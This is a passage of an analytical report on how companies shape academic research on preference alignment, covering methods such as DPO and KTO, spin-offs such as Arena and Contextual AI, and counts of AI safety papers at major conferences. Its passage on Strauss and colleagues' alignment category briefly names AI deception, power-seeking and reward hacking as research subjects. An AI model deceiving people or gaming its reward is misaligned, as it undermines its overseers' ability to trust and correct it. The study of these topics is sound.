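The team used that public data to train models of 1 to 30 billion parameters and had GPT-4 judge the results. When neither method was preceded by fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on the Llama models, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. Replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's score on a school mathematics test from 40 to 53.5 percent.

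Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested whether KTO depended on paired answers. They kept only one answer per prompt from a public dataset, which cut the training data by 72 percent. KTO trained on this smaller set won 63 percent of comparisons against a standard answer, while DPO trained on all the data won 60 percent. The margin of error was nearly 4 points each way, so the results suggest that KTO kept up with DPO on far less data. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when people's comparisons are consistent and contain few mistakes, because KTO gives little weight to examples that look very hard to learn and may ignore some necessary ones.

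Commercial demand clearly shaped how KTO was presented, and probably the choice of problem. It is less likely to be why Ethayarajh entered the field. He had already worked on Stanford Human Preferences, one of the training sets, and DPO had already made preference methods popular at Stanford. The company may have led him to switch from one question about preferences to another.

Contextual AI released its code and 56 trained models, so others could build on KTO without joining the company. Two months after the KTO paper, *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) adapted the method to image generators. Researchers could have adopted KTO because it worked and was free, regardless of whether they saw commercial demand for it.

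Contextual AI raised $80 million in 2024. According to Reuters' *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says*, DeepMind agreed in May 2026 to recruit Kiela and more than 20 researchers, and DeepMind's parent company paid $80 million to $90 million in the deal. Neither company confirmed the report. If it is right, a start-up with a Stanford link ended up as a way for a much larger company to hire researchers.

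### Nexusflow, the Tsinghua companies and SynthLabs

Arena is the clearest case in which the academic work came before the company. In several other cases, the company already existed when its founders' university groups published their best-known work on preferences.

| Company | Started | Link to a research group | Work on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | 2019 | Tsinghua University's knowledge engineering group | Papers on RLHF for its ChatGLM chatbot, after the company |
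| ModelBest | 2022 | Tsinghua's language processing group | UltraFeedback dataset, 2023, after the company |
| Nexusflow | 2023 | Berkeley | Theory of RLHF, January 2023; Starling model, November 2023 |
| Contextual AI | 2023 | Kiela's post at Stanford | KTO, after the company |
| SynthLabs | 2024 | EleutherAI, a non-profit | RLHF software and experiments, before the company |
| Arena | 2025 | Berkeley | Chatbot Arena, 2023, before the company |

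Nexusflow's chief executive, Jiantao Jiao, was a Berkeley professor. In November 2023 he and several Berkeley colleagues released Starling, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. They had GPT-4 rank seven answers to each of about 183,000 prompts, which gave about 3.8 million pairwise comparisons. They trained a reward model on the rankings, then used it to train the chatbot with reinforcement learning. Nexusflow itself released the next version in March 2024.

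Jiao's research interest probably brought RLHF to Nexusflow, although Starling on its own could suggest that the company drew a university group into RLHF. Jiao had already published on the theory of RLHF in January 2023 with Banghua Zhu and Michael Jordan, who later co-wrote the Chatbot Arena paper. Nexusflow also began with a different product, language models that operate other software.

The Tsinghua companies predate ChatGPT, so the surge in demand for RLHF skills that followed it cannot explain their founding, but it could have influenced their academic partners' later work. In 2024 Zhipu and Tsinghua researchers described how they had used human comparisons to improve ChatGLM, the company's chatbot. The research problem came from the firm's product, which is stronger evidence of influence than a shared affiliation. However, the Tsinghua group had been building language models with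 Zhipu for years and might have turned to RLHF anyway.

ModelBest's influence is harder to judge. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor who co-founded the company, also co-authored UltraFeedback, a public dataset of GPT-4's ratings of other models' answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained some of their models on it. Such a dataset can lead other researchers to study preferences by making the experiments less expensive, but a university group without a company could have released the same one.

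SynthLabs is a borderline case because it did not come out of a university lab but worked with academics soon after it started. Its founders include Louis Castricato, who had worked on RLHF at EleutherAI, a non-profit that began as a group of volunteers. A 2024 paper on reward models that write out their reasoning had authors from SynthLabs and Stanford, including Rafael Rafailov and Chelsea Finn, who had already helped develop DPO the year before.

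### Professors who are also founders

A professor with shares in a company gains if her students work on its problems. She may suggest a thesis topic because it interests her, because it would help the company, or both, and the student may find it hard to refuse. She also has a reason to delay a paper that would help a competitor. But a professor who founded a company knows which problems arise in practice and can offer data that no other group has.

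This conflict is more visible for some of the three academics than for others. Kiela listed his company on the KTO paper. Jiao held both his positions when Starling came out. Stoica had no Arena company to declare when the Chatbot Arena paper appeared in March 2024, because he and his co-founders set it up 13 months later. Quinn reports that Stoica became Arena's chairman and was for a time its head of machine learning, while The Next Web (2026) still describes him as a Berkeley professor. Readers of any new paper from his group on ranking models would have good reason to want to know about his stake.

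The University of California, Berkeley's parent system, also has a financial interest in Arena, because its investment office helped to lead the company's first two funding rounds. In LMArena's announcement of the seed round, the office's chief investment officer said that supporting innovation from labs such as Berkeley's was essential. The system employs one of the company's founders and profits if the company does well. This weakens the usual safeguard, in which a university with no financial interest reviews a professor's outside work, but it does not show that anyone at Berkeley pressured researchers.

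Arena has a further conflict of interest because it ranks models made by companies that pay it. Angelopoulos responds that anyone can inspect how Arena calculates the ranking. This lets outsiders check the arithmetic, but it is less useful for checking decisions such as which models visitors see most often. Zhang mentions allegations of bias in that selection.

### How far the influence could spread

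Few academics deal directly with these companies. The Chatbot Arena paper had 11 authors, the KTO paper had five, and Arena's first round of grants went to seven professors. That makes at most 23 people, including several who already worked on preferences or evaluation. Adding the other four companies and everyone's students might bring the total to a few hundred. By comparison, academics without a company co-author posted about 28,500 AI preprints in 2025.

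Any large effect of spin-offs on students' choice of research topics would have to come through example. A student might read that Arena had grown from a weekend project at Berkeley into a company worth $3.1 billion, and pick a similar topic hoping to do the same. Researchers could test this by surveying students who took up evaluation or preference learning after Arena's seed round in May 2025 about what influenced them. They could also compare research groups near a spin-off with similar groups elsewhere. If work on these topics grew faster near the spin-off, and only after the investment became public, the spin-off's example would be a plausible cause.

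Growth in research on human preferences across university labs in 2023 would not show that Arena's success as a company drew students to the subject, because Arena was still a student project then. The effect would be difficult to test even after 2025, because the industry's attention had begun to shift from human preferences to rewards that a program can check. Some students might have been copying Arena's success while others were leaving its subject.

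## How many academic alignment papers show a company link

Few academics deal directly with spin-offs, but companies also appear on university papers through co-authors, interns, grants and donated compute. A full count would check every paper on preference alignment for all of these links. The large counts from 2025 and 2026 are less complete. Some measure how fast AI safety research has grown and others record where its authors work, but none covers preference alignment alone.

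### Safety papers at three conferences

In 2026 a group of researchers classified all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, had accepted since 2019. They gave the title and abstract of each paper to a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which chose one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning work on misalignment and the risks of the most capable models
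- truthfulness, reliability and the explanation of models' decisions
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities.

The model then assigned every safety paper to one of 17 subjects, such as interpretability or alignment training. The researchers published their instructions to the model and its reasoning about individual papers, so outsiders can check its decisions.

| Year | Safety research as a share of the total | Papers on safety | Total accepted |
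|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The conferences accepted more than twice as many papers in 2026 as in 2022, but that growth accounts for little of the rise in safety research. If safety papers had made up the same share of accepted papers as in 2022, there would have been about 115 of them in 2026 instead of 999. The share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, when it almost tripled.

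Alignment training, the subject closest to preference alignment, accounts for 457 of the 2,328 safety papers, or 20 percent, behind interpretability with 657. Adversarial robustness, which deals with inputs designed to make a model fail, has 298 papers, and red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, has 286. Alignment training makes up only 0.8 percent of all the papers the conferences accepted.

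That is a surprisingly small number for a subject that interested companies so much. Part of the reason may be that many papers on preference methods do not present themselves as safety research. In the DPO abstract, Rafailov and colleagues begin with the difficulty of precisely controlling what a language model does, then describe RLHF as complex and often unstable. The abstract for SimPO, a later variant by Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen, similarly describes the method as simpler and more effective than DPO, according to the text in Paper Digest's *Most Influential NEURIPS 2024 Paper* (2026). A language model given only these abstracts could reasonably classify either paper as general capabilities research. The 457 papers are therefore probably a minimum count of preference research at these conferences.

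A second classification, in Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), supports the overall trend. It covered 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers made up 1.5 percent of the total in 2023, 4.0 percent in 2024 and 6.4 percent in 2025, very close to the figures for the three conferences. Alignment training's share of safety papers was also similar, at 398 of 2,182, or 18 percent.

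The two counts are not fully independent, because they share many papers and both rely on DeepSeek models. To check for errors, Silva repeated the work on samples with Gemma, a model from a different family. The two models gave the same answer 98 percent of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, and 85 percent of the time on the harder question of whether that concern was one of the paper's main goals. Most papers pass this second test, so two models would often agree on it by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A human reviewer checked 34 of the disagreements and agreed with the DeepSeek model on 29.

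The harder question removed almost a third of the papers that had passed the first screening as safety research, cutting the total from 3,172 to 2,182. Without it, the field would have looked about 45% larger. The growth since 2022 is much too large to be explained by how strictly the researchers defined safety research, but the exact share in any year depends on that definition.

Both classifications also miss the large amount of safety research that appears outside the main conference programmes, in workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts. The figures are therefore better evidence of how mainstream conferences have taken up the subject than of the field's size.

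### Links to safety organisations and funders

The three-conference study also checked the safety papers for links to organisations. It searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. Of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text could be retrieved, about 600 had a confirmed link.

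In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 that the researchers could retrieve had one, or 16 percent. Nine papers are too few for a useful baseline, but the previous seven years together give a better comparison. Subtracting the 150 from the 600 linked papers leaves about 450 for 2019 to 2025, roughly a third of the 1,329 safety papers the conferences accepted in those years. The linked share in 2026 was about half that, although the number of linked papers kept rising. Most of the field's recent growth came from people with no visible connection to the organisations on the list.

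A paper can be linked to an organisation on the list without being linked to a company. MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, led the most papers, with 48. Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, led 46, and Google DeepMind led 42. Among funders, researchers credited Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. All three are philanthropic. A paper by Mila students with a grant from Open Philanthropy would count as linked even if no company was involved.

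The opposite mistake, counting a company-linked paper as unlinked, is probably more common in preference alignment. The companies in the results, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all have large safety teams. There is no obvious reason for a list of safety organisations to include every firm that takes post-training interns or gives away computing time. Microsoft employees co-wrote the CPO paper, Alibaba's intern programme supported RRHF, and KTO has authors at Contextual AI. If the list leaves out those three firms, papers like these would count as unlinked unless they matched another name on it. The 804 unlinked papers from 2026 therefore can't be assumed to have no company involvement.

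The count also misses some affiliations with organisations that are on the list. The researchers estimate that they missed around 10 percent of affiliations, partly because they didn't search text deep in the appendices, where some credits appear. If they missed the same proportion of linked papers in 2026, the true number would be about 167 and the share 17 or 18 percent. That correction is small compared with the uncertainty about which companies the list should include.

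Affiliations measure company involvement more directly. Authors from Google DeepMind appear on 107 of the safety papers, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51. These add up to 232, but a paper with authors from two of the companies counts twice, so between 107 and 232 papers have at least one such author. That is about 5 to 10 percent of the papers with full text. Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107 papers. The other 65 may have been led by academics, fellows on a training programme or another company.

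About a quarter of AI preprints overall had both a university and a company author between 2021 and 2025. The lower figure for safety papers could mean that companies are less involved in this field than in the rest of AI, or that most company authors on safety papers work for firms other than these three. The second explanation seems quite likely, given how many companies do post-training.

### Five companies and six universities

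In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) selected papers by institution instead of by conference. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, drawn from five companies and six universities. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

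They first kept papers whose titles or abstracts contained words such as "safety", "alignment" or "robustness", which removed about half. An OpenAI model then checked the rest and removed around two-thirds, leaving 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. Finally, a model placed each paper in exactly one of eight categories, one of which was alignment.

Their broad definition of alignment covers any work to make AI systems behave in line with human values, expectations and intentions, including making them "functional, helpful, and harmless". It also includes work on deception, power-seeking, and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. A paper that uses DPO to make a chatbot more useful to customers would fit, and so would a theoretical paper on power-seeking. Each paper can have only one category, so a project that trains a model on preferences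 to reduce racial bias has to go under either alignment or ethics.

One row in the study, labelled as all generative AI research, lists 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers. These add up to 8,261, not 9,439. The difference of 1,178 equals the number of safety papers, so the row evidently leaves them out. The table below adds them back in.

Strauss and colleagues also give totals that divide credit for each paper among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper. These totals are smaller because authors at other institutions get some of the credit.

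| Method of counting | Group | Safety papers | All generative AI papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | Universities | 795 | 6,899 | 11.5% |
| Whole papers | Companies | 383 | 2,540 | 15.1% |
| Divided by author | Universities | 438 | 3,578 | 12.2% |
| Divided by author | Companies | 255 | 1,527 | 16.7% |

The universities produced about two-thirds of the safety papers by the first method (795 of 1,178) and 63 percent by the second (438 of 693). By either method, the companies devoted a larger share of their research to safety than the universities did. The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while ethics and bias had become mainly a university subject. Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives and a long-standing concern at some companies about catastrophic risk shaped the companies' priorities.

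They remark in a footnote that they found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the two groups, but they give no figure. It cannot be worked out from the totals either. The university and company papers add up to exactly 1,178, so a joint paper must count either in one group only or twice.

Much of the apparent conflict between this remark and the finding that about a quarter of language-processing papers are joint comes from how narrowly the finding defines "joint". It counts a paper only if it has authors from both the five companies and the six universities. CPO would not qualify, because Johns Hopkins is not among the six, and neither would a Stanford paper with a co-author at NVIDIA.

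The study also assigns each author a single institution. Weizhe Yuan, who lists both Meta and New York University on the self-rewarding paper, would count for only one of them. This rule is sensible for dividing credit, but it misses the closest links between companies and universities, which are people with posts at both.

The comparison leaves out many authors, as the difference between the two counts shows. The six universities have 795 safety papers, or 438 when credit is divided by author. If the larger figure counts each paper once, people at those universities held about 55 percent of the credit for these papers and people elsewhere held the other 45 percent. Many of these outside authors were surely at other universities, but some could have been at Amazon, Salesforce, a start-up or one of the five companies.

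All six universities are American, which leaves out some of the places where research grew fastest. Xia, Zhu and colleagues searched 77 computer science conferences for papers on language models in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025). They found 503 papers in 2019, 2,027 in 2022 and 7,109 in 2024. Google ranked first or second by number of papers every year from 2019 to 2023, and Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were also near the top in the early years. By 2024 universities had overtaken many of the companies, and the leaders included Tsinghua, Zhejiang, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

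A ranking of institutions cannot show whether companies contributed to the universities' papers. Xia and colleagues suggest that universities gained ground partly because they collaborated more with industry and could use openly released models. If so, some of the papers that moved universities up the ranking would have had company authors, and others would have relied on a company's model but had no company author.

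### The estimate that preference methods dominate

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a far higher figure for preference research in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*. They estimate that "general alignment", their name for RLHF, DPO and other methods that compress what people want into a single score, made up 82.9 percent of alignment publications by 2025. They use the figure to argue that the field neglects situations in which values conflict, people reasonably disagree or a request is ambiguous.

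They got it by running four Google Scholar searches, one for general alignment and three for the kinds of research they want to see more of. Every search also required "LLM" or "large language model". The table lists some of the search terms.

| Category | Examples of search terms |
|---|---|
| General alignment | RLHF, instruction tuning, direct preference optimization, preference learning, reward modeling, Constitutional AI |
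| Structural alignment | multi-objective alignment, Pareto optimal, constrained optimization, alignment tax |
| Legitimacy | pluralistic alignment, value disagreement, social choice, personalized alignment |
| Interactional alignment | ambiguity resolution, clarification questions, interactive alignment |

The 82.9 percent is a share of the papers these four searches returned. None of the searches was specifically for interpretability, red-teaming or control (the study of how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned), so a paper on one of these subjects would count only if it contained one of the search terms.

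In the three-conference classification, alignment training made up 20 percent of safety papers. Counting only those 457 papers and the 164 on scalable oversight would raise the share to 74 percent (457 of 621). Preference training would then appear to dominate, even though the research would be the same.

The search terms for general alignment also match papers on other subjects. Instruction tuning, the first step of the InstructGPT pipeline, needs no comparisons between answers, so the search would include a paper on fine-tuning a medical chatbot on written examples. Google Scholar normally searches the full text, and since ChatGPT's release a paper on almost any use of language models may mention RLHF when explaining how they work. A paper criticising RLHF for ignoring minorities could match both the first search and the one for legitimacy.

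Some errors would instead make the share of general alignment too low. "Constrained optimization" and "Pareto optimal" are common engineering terms, so a paper on scheduling deliveries with a language model could match without having anything to do with alignment. These errors are probably less frequent, because RLHF is part of the standard description of a chatbot.

The trend may be more informative than the level. In 2022 the four categories were fairly even, and structural alignment alone had 32.9 percent. General alignment then became the largest category, although research in the other three still grew three- to fourfold. The search terms affect this trend too, since nobody could mention direct preference optimization by name before May 2023. The 2025 figures also include only papers that Google Scholar had indexed by January.

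Papers mentioning preference methods probably became far more common after 2022, but the estimate does not show that these methods make up four-fifths of alignment research. It also combines papers from companies and universities, so it cannot be used to work out how many academics worked on the subject or had help from a firm.

### What a handful of famous papers can show

Reading papers one at a time would reveal company links that automatic counts miss, such as an internship footnote or thanks for donated processors. A reader could take the most cited papers on preference alignment with a university first author and record each paper's company affiliations, internships, compute donors and other funders. Setting the selection rule in advance would stop the reader from choosing papers that support a favourite theory. DPO would be near the top of the list. Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition*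 (2026) ranks it second among NeurIPS 2023 papers by citations in research papers and patents, and Paper Digest ranks SimPO fifth for 2024.

Of four well-known papers with university first authors, CPO and KTO have company co-authors and involved internships, while DPO and Chatbot Arena list no company affiliation.

Acknowledgements also need interpretation. A professor may thank a company for a gift that paid for an unrelated student. A group that fine-tunes Llama relies on Meta more than a group with $1,000 in credits relies on its donor, but it may mention Llama only in its description of the experiment.

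A sample of 12 papers would also be too small to estimate how common company links are. If 6 of 12 papers chosen at random had a company link, the true share could easily be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent.

The most cited papers probably overrepresent companies. Strauss and colleagues estimate that, after controlling for subject, a company paper has around a 9 percent chance of being among the most cited 1 percent, compared with below 2 percent for a university paper. They do not estimate the chance for joint papers separately, but this bias would be large if joint papers had the same advantage.

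Suppose 250 of 1,000 papers with a university first author also have a company author. If 9 percent of these joint papers and 2 percent of the other 750 become famous, there will be 22 or 23 famous joint papers and 15 other famous ones. Joint papers would then make up about 60 percent of the famous papers, compared with 25 percent of all the papers. Someone who read only twelve of the famous papers would find a company author on about seven, and would think that companies were more than twice as involved as they were.

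A useful audit would also need a comparison set of papers on another subject, from the same years and preferably the same universities. Suppose 40 percent of university papers on preferences had a company link. If 40 percent of university papers on computer vision had one too, the figure would reflect how AI research works in general and would be little evidence of demand for post-training.

### Links without influence and influence without links

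A researcher with a company link may have chosen their topic for other reasons. Haoran Xu, for example, was interested in translation before working with Microsoft. Counting every link as influence would therefore exaggerate companies' effect on research.

The hope of a job produces the opposite error, because it can change a student's topic without appearing anywhere in her paper. Strauss and colleagues point out that academics constantly move to company laboratories and back, even though academic and company researchers seldom write papers together. A researcher who has just returned to a university after two years at a company can publish on the same problem as before in a paper that lists only the university.

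To see how these errors combine, suppose a field has 100 papers and it is somehow possible to know which topics were a response to commercial demand.

| | Demand changed the topic | Demand did not change the topic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company link on the paper | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| No company link | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Of the 100 papers, 25 show a company link, and firms' demand changed the topics of 25. These totals match only because 15 papers have a link that didn't affect their topic and another 15 have topics that demand changed but no visible link. Counting links therefore misclassifies 30 papers. If ten more students with no company connection had chosen their topics to help them get a job, demand would have changed 35 topics, but the count would still be 25.

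The same problem affects the fall in the share of safety papers with a tracked link, which was about a third from 2019 to 2025 and 16 percent in 2026. Newcomers who took up the subject out of curiosity or concern about AI would have lowered the share, but so would those who took it up because companies were hiring, if they had not yet been hired.

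## Whether the channels changed what academics chose to study

A channel changed academic research only to the extent that academics would have studied something else without it. Suppose university groups published 1,000 papers on preference alignment in a year and would have published 900 if no company had offered internships. Internships would then account for 100 papers, regardless of how many of the 1,000 acknowledged an internship in a footnote. Researchers can't observe the 900, so they have to estimate it by comparing people, places or years that differ in their exposure to firms.

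A channel can also add papers without changing anyone's topic. A group that had planned three papers on reward models might write five with donated compute.

### A rule for choosing a topic

Blandinières and Pellens (2021), in *Scientist's industry engagement and the research agenda*, treat the choice of topic as a problem of allocation. A scientist has limited time and money, and each topic has its own likely benefits and risks. A simple version of this idea is:

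value of a topic = interest + expected recognition + career return + resources − cost of switching

Interest is how much the researcher wants to know the answer. Expected recognition covers publications, citations and standing among colleagues. Career return is the value of the jobs the topic could lead to. Resources are the compute, data and money available for the work. The cost of switching includes the time to learn a new subject and the loss of an advantage in the old one. Nobody adds up scores like this, and the parts affect one another, since recognition also helps people get jobs. The rule still helps separate different causes.

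In an invented example, two doctoral students working on machine translation are considering a move to preference alignment, and they differ only in how much it interests them.

| Student and topic | Interest | Recognition | Career return | Resources | Cost of switching | Value | Value without career return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, preferences | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 8 |
| A, translation | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 10 |
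| B, preferences | 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 11 |
| B, translation | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 10 |

Both students move to preferences when job prospects are counted. Job prospects give preferences a 3-point advantage over translation. Student A's total is only 1 point higher for preferences, so A would stay in translation if job prospects were left out. Student B's total is 4 points higher, so B would move anyway. Their later papers could look exactly alike, even though job prospects decided the choice for only one of them.

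Commercial demand therefore has the most effect on people who were nearly undecided between topics. If most students already had a clear favourite, even a huge rise in pay may change few of their topics, but a small rise may be enough to change many when most had no strong preference.

### Other reasons to study preferences

The table places the four channels and six rival causes in the rule.

| Influence | What it changes | Who supplied it |
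|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Career return | Firms |
| Internships and joint papers | Career return, resources, cost of switching | Firms and professors |
| Compute and grant programmes | Resources | Firms, philanthropists and governments |
| Spin-offs | Career return, resources | Academics and investors |
| ChatGPT's scientific interest | Interest, recognition | OpenAI |
| Open model weights | Resources | Meta and other developers |
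| Cheap methods | Resources, cost of switching | Universities and firms |
| Public preference data | Resources | Anthropic, universities and others |
| Leaderboards | Recognition | Mostly academics, ranking mostly firms' models |
| Concern about AI risk | Interest | Researchers, philanthropists and some firms |

ChatGPT gave researchers a good scientific reason to study RLHF. A modest amount of extra training had turned a text predictor into something millions of people wanted to talk to, and it was not obvious why the training worked so well or where it would fail. A student could choose to study RLHF out of interest in these questions, without wanting a job at OpenAI.

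Open weights, public data and methods that needed little compute made the subject practical. A group could download LLaMA, train it with DPO on Anthropic's comparisons and have a result within days. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language-processing researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). Several similarly described shared software as a kind of implicit funding, because it lets a group do work it could not otherwise afford. It also makes projects that don't fit the available tools relatively more expensive.

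Leaderboards are a quick way to show that a method works. Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees felt that a better benchmark score was the only result that reviewers accepted without further justification. Researchers can get such a score from a new variant of DPO, but usually not from a critique of the assumptions behind preference training.

Concern about AI risk also came before the hiring boom. Philanthropists were already funding alignment research in early 2022, and many respondents to that year's NLP Community Metasurvey, a survey of language-processing researchers, feared that AI could cause a catastrophe this century. But researchers who were worried about AI risk might prefer to study interpretability or theory rather than preference training, so this concern explains the growth of alignment research better than the growth of DPO papers.

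### Why the causes cannot be added up

Several of these rival causes came from the same companies that were hiring. OpenAI made ChatGPT, Meta released LLaMA, and Anthropic published its comparisons. Even DPO, which came from Stanford, was a less computationally demanding way to solve a problem that OpenAI's use of RLHF had made prominent. Compared with a world in which no company took an interest in post-training, nearly all the growth in preference papers is attributable to firms, because most of these causes would be missing as well as the jobs.

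A narrower question is how academics' choices would have differed if ChatGPT, the open models and the public data had still existed, but the extra jobs, internships, grants and spin-offs had not. The difference must be smaller than in the broader question, because a student could still have downloaded LLaMA out of curiosity. Meta's decision to give a model away changed what academics could study, but Meta was not paying them for post-training skills.

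The causes overlap even on the narrower question. A hypothetical student might favour translation by 2 points if preference alignment offered neither good jobs nor an open model. If the jobs and the model each add 3 points to preference alignment, it leads by 4 with both and by 1 with only one. Removing either cause alone wouldn't change the student's choice, so neither seems to matter, even though the student would have stayed in translation if both had been missing.

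Another student starts out favoring translation by 4 points. Together, the two causes put preferences ahead by 2, but removing either one puts translation back ahead by 1. Each cause therefore appears to account for the whole decision, and their shares add up to 200 percent. For the same reason, an estimate that 30 percent of papers depended on jobs and 50 percent on open models would not mean that everything else accounted for the remaining 20 percent.

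### What it costs to move a scientist

The best evidence on how much money it takes to get scientists to switch topics comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists respond when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks for research on a particular subject. Each call sets aside about $2 million to $3 million for a fairly narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Scientists who would have to change their work a great deal have less reason to apply. Myers used the money on offer, the distance between each scientist's work and the topic, and whether they applied to estimate how much money makes up for a given change of direction.

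Myers measured distance with an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine uses to find similar documents. The similarity of documents a and b is:

Sim(a, b) = Σ w_j,a × w_j,b, where w_j,x = λ_j,x × √(1/f_j)

Here f_j is how common topic j is across all documents, and λ_j,x depends on how often that topic occurs in document x. A shared topic adds λ_j,a × λ_j,b / f_j to the total, so rare topics count for more. If the λ values are equal, a topic with a frequency of 1 percent adds 25 times as much as one with a frequency of 25 percent. In AI research, two papers on the Bradley–Terry model would score as much closer than two that share only the use of neural networks.

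The online appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* illustrates the scale with a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Possible next projects, from most to least similar, are a dengue vaccine trial in the same species, a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. Each project on this list is about one standard deviation from the next. A scientist would need a fourfold increase in expected grant money to accept a change of that size. An earlier abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at $1 million a year.

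*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019), a summary for a general audience, estimates that it takes roughly $4 million to change a scientist's work by 30 percent. That is more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. Microsoft's usual maximum of $20,000 in credits is 0.5 percent of that amount.

The $4 million figure doesn't apply directly to computer science. Biomedical equipment often costs over $100,000 apiece, whereas a translation researcher who moves to preference training can keep the same processors and most of the same code. NIH staff also told Myers that they used these calls to fill gaps, often in subjects scientists had been avoiding, while companies were asking for research on something already popular. But even if AI researchers cost a tenth as much to move, a 30 percent change would cost $400,000, and $20,000 would cover only a twentieth of that.

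Small grants could still attract academics whose work was already close to what the funder wanted. According to the American Economic Association, scientists in Myers's data were much more responsive to calls that closely matched their existing work. If the same held for company programmes, they would mostly recruit people who needed little persuasion, and the acknowledgements in papers would make the companies' influence on what academics studied look larger than it was.

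Doctoral students are probably much easier to persuade to change topics than the scientists in Myers's study. A first-year student has few publications and no laboratory to re-equip, so she gives up little by switching. She is also the person most likely to want a company job, and unlike a grant, a salary is money she can spend on herself. The findings on grants are therefore weak evidence against the hiring channel.

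Researchers who change subject can also lose recognition. According to a Nature Asia press release on their 2025 paper in *Nature*, Hill, Yin and colleagues analysed 25.8 million scientific papers from 1970 to 2015. The further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact the new work tended to have. Papers on COVID-19 generally had high impact because people wanted the information, but papers by researchers from distant fields had much less.

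The same may have happened after ChatGPT. Demand for papers on language models would have raised the recognition any researcher could expect from writing one, and raised it most for those who already knew language processing or reinforcement learning. They could have switched to the topic for citations alone.

### Order of events

Several of the channels came too late to have started the growth in preference papers. The increase in RLHF papers that Lambert noticed from August 2023 began before Microsoft had chosen the winners of its open call, and well before OpenAI's Fast Grants existed or Arena became a company. The share of joint papers in language processing had already peaked in 2022.

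Hiring could explain the increase that Lambert noticed, because companies were already looking for people with RLHF experience by early 2023. Interest in ChatGPT and the release of LLaMA also came early enough. DPO appeared about three months before the increase, which is roughly how long a quick follow-up paper takes. The timing therefore fits the arrival of methods that need little compute slightly better than it fits jobs, but a student who started looking for a marketable topic that spring would have finished a paper at about the same time.

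Researchers can also respond to money before they receive it. In a study of large company sites, described below, nearby academics began to change their research when the company announced its plans, on average two years before the site opened. A professor could have taken up RLHF in the hope of a grant that did not yet exist. It is less plausible that researchers anticipated spin-offs, since hardly anyone in 2023 could have foreseen that a student website would become a company worth billions.

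The change in firms' training recipes offers another chance to check whether firms or academics moved first. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, companies put more effort into rewards that a program can check. If academics choose topics for the job market, their papers should have moved in the same direction soon afterwards. But R1 was also a striking scientific result with a published method, so academics with no interest in a job also had reason to follow it.

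### Exposure to firms

If companies change what academics study, the effect should be larger where academics have more contact with them. Xia (2024), in *How Does Industry Shape Academic Science*, tested this across many sciences. A firm planning a large new site typically considers dozens of places, and a trade magazine reports the winning county and the runners-up. Xia used 105 of these records from 2000 to 2015 to compare university scientists in the winning counties with similar scientists in the counties that narrowly lost. All of them were there before the decision, so the results do not simply reflect new arrivals.

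Xia compares the change over time in the number of relevant papers by scientists in the winning and losing counties. If scientists in the winning county went from 10 relevant papers to 14, and those in the losing county went from 10 to 12, the estimated effect would be two papers. A paper counted as relevant to a firm if it was on one of the 20 most common subjects among the academic papers that the firm's patents cited.

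As a result, scientists in the winning counties produced 19.7 percent more relevant papers, and the overall number and quality of their papers did not fall. The effect shrank with distance from the site and appeared only when the firm funded research and employed highly skilled people.

The shift remained when Xia left out everyone who had received the firm's money or written papers with its staff. New sites had an effect but expansions of existing ones did not, although an expansion also brings more money and possible co-authors. Xia concludes that the main cause was a change in scientists' attention as they began to anticipate future opportunities. If so, counting grants and joint papers would miss much of a company's influence, as it misses the influence on students who hope for a job.

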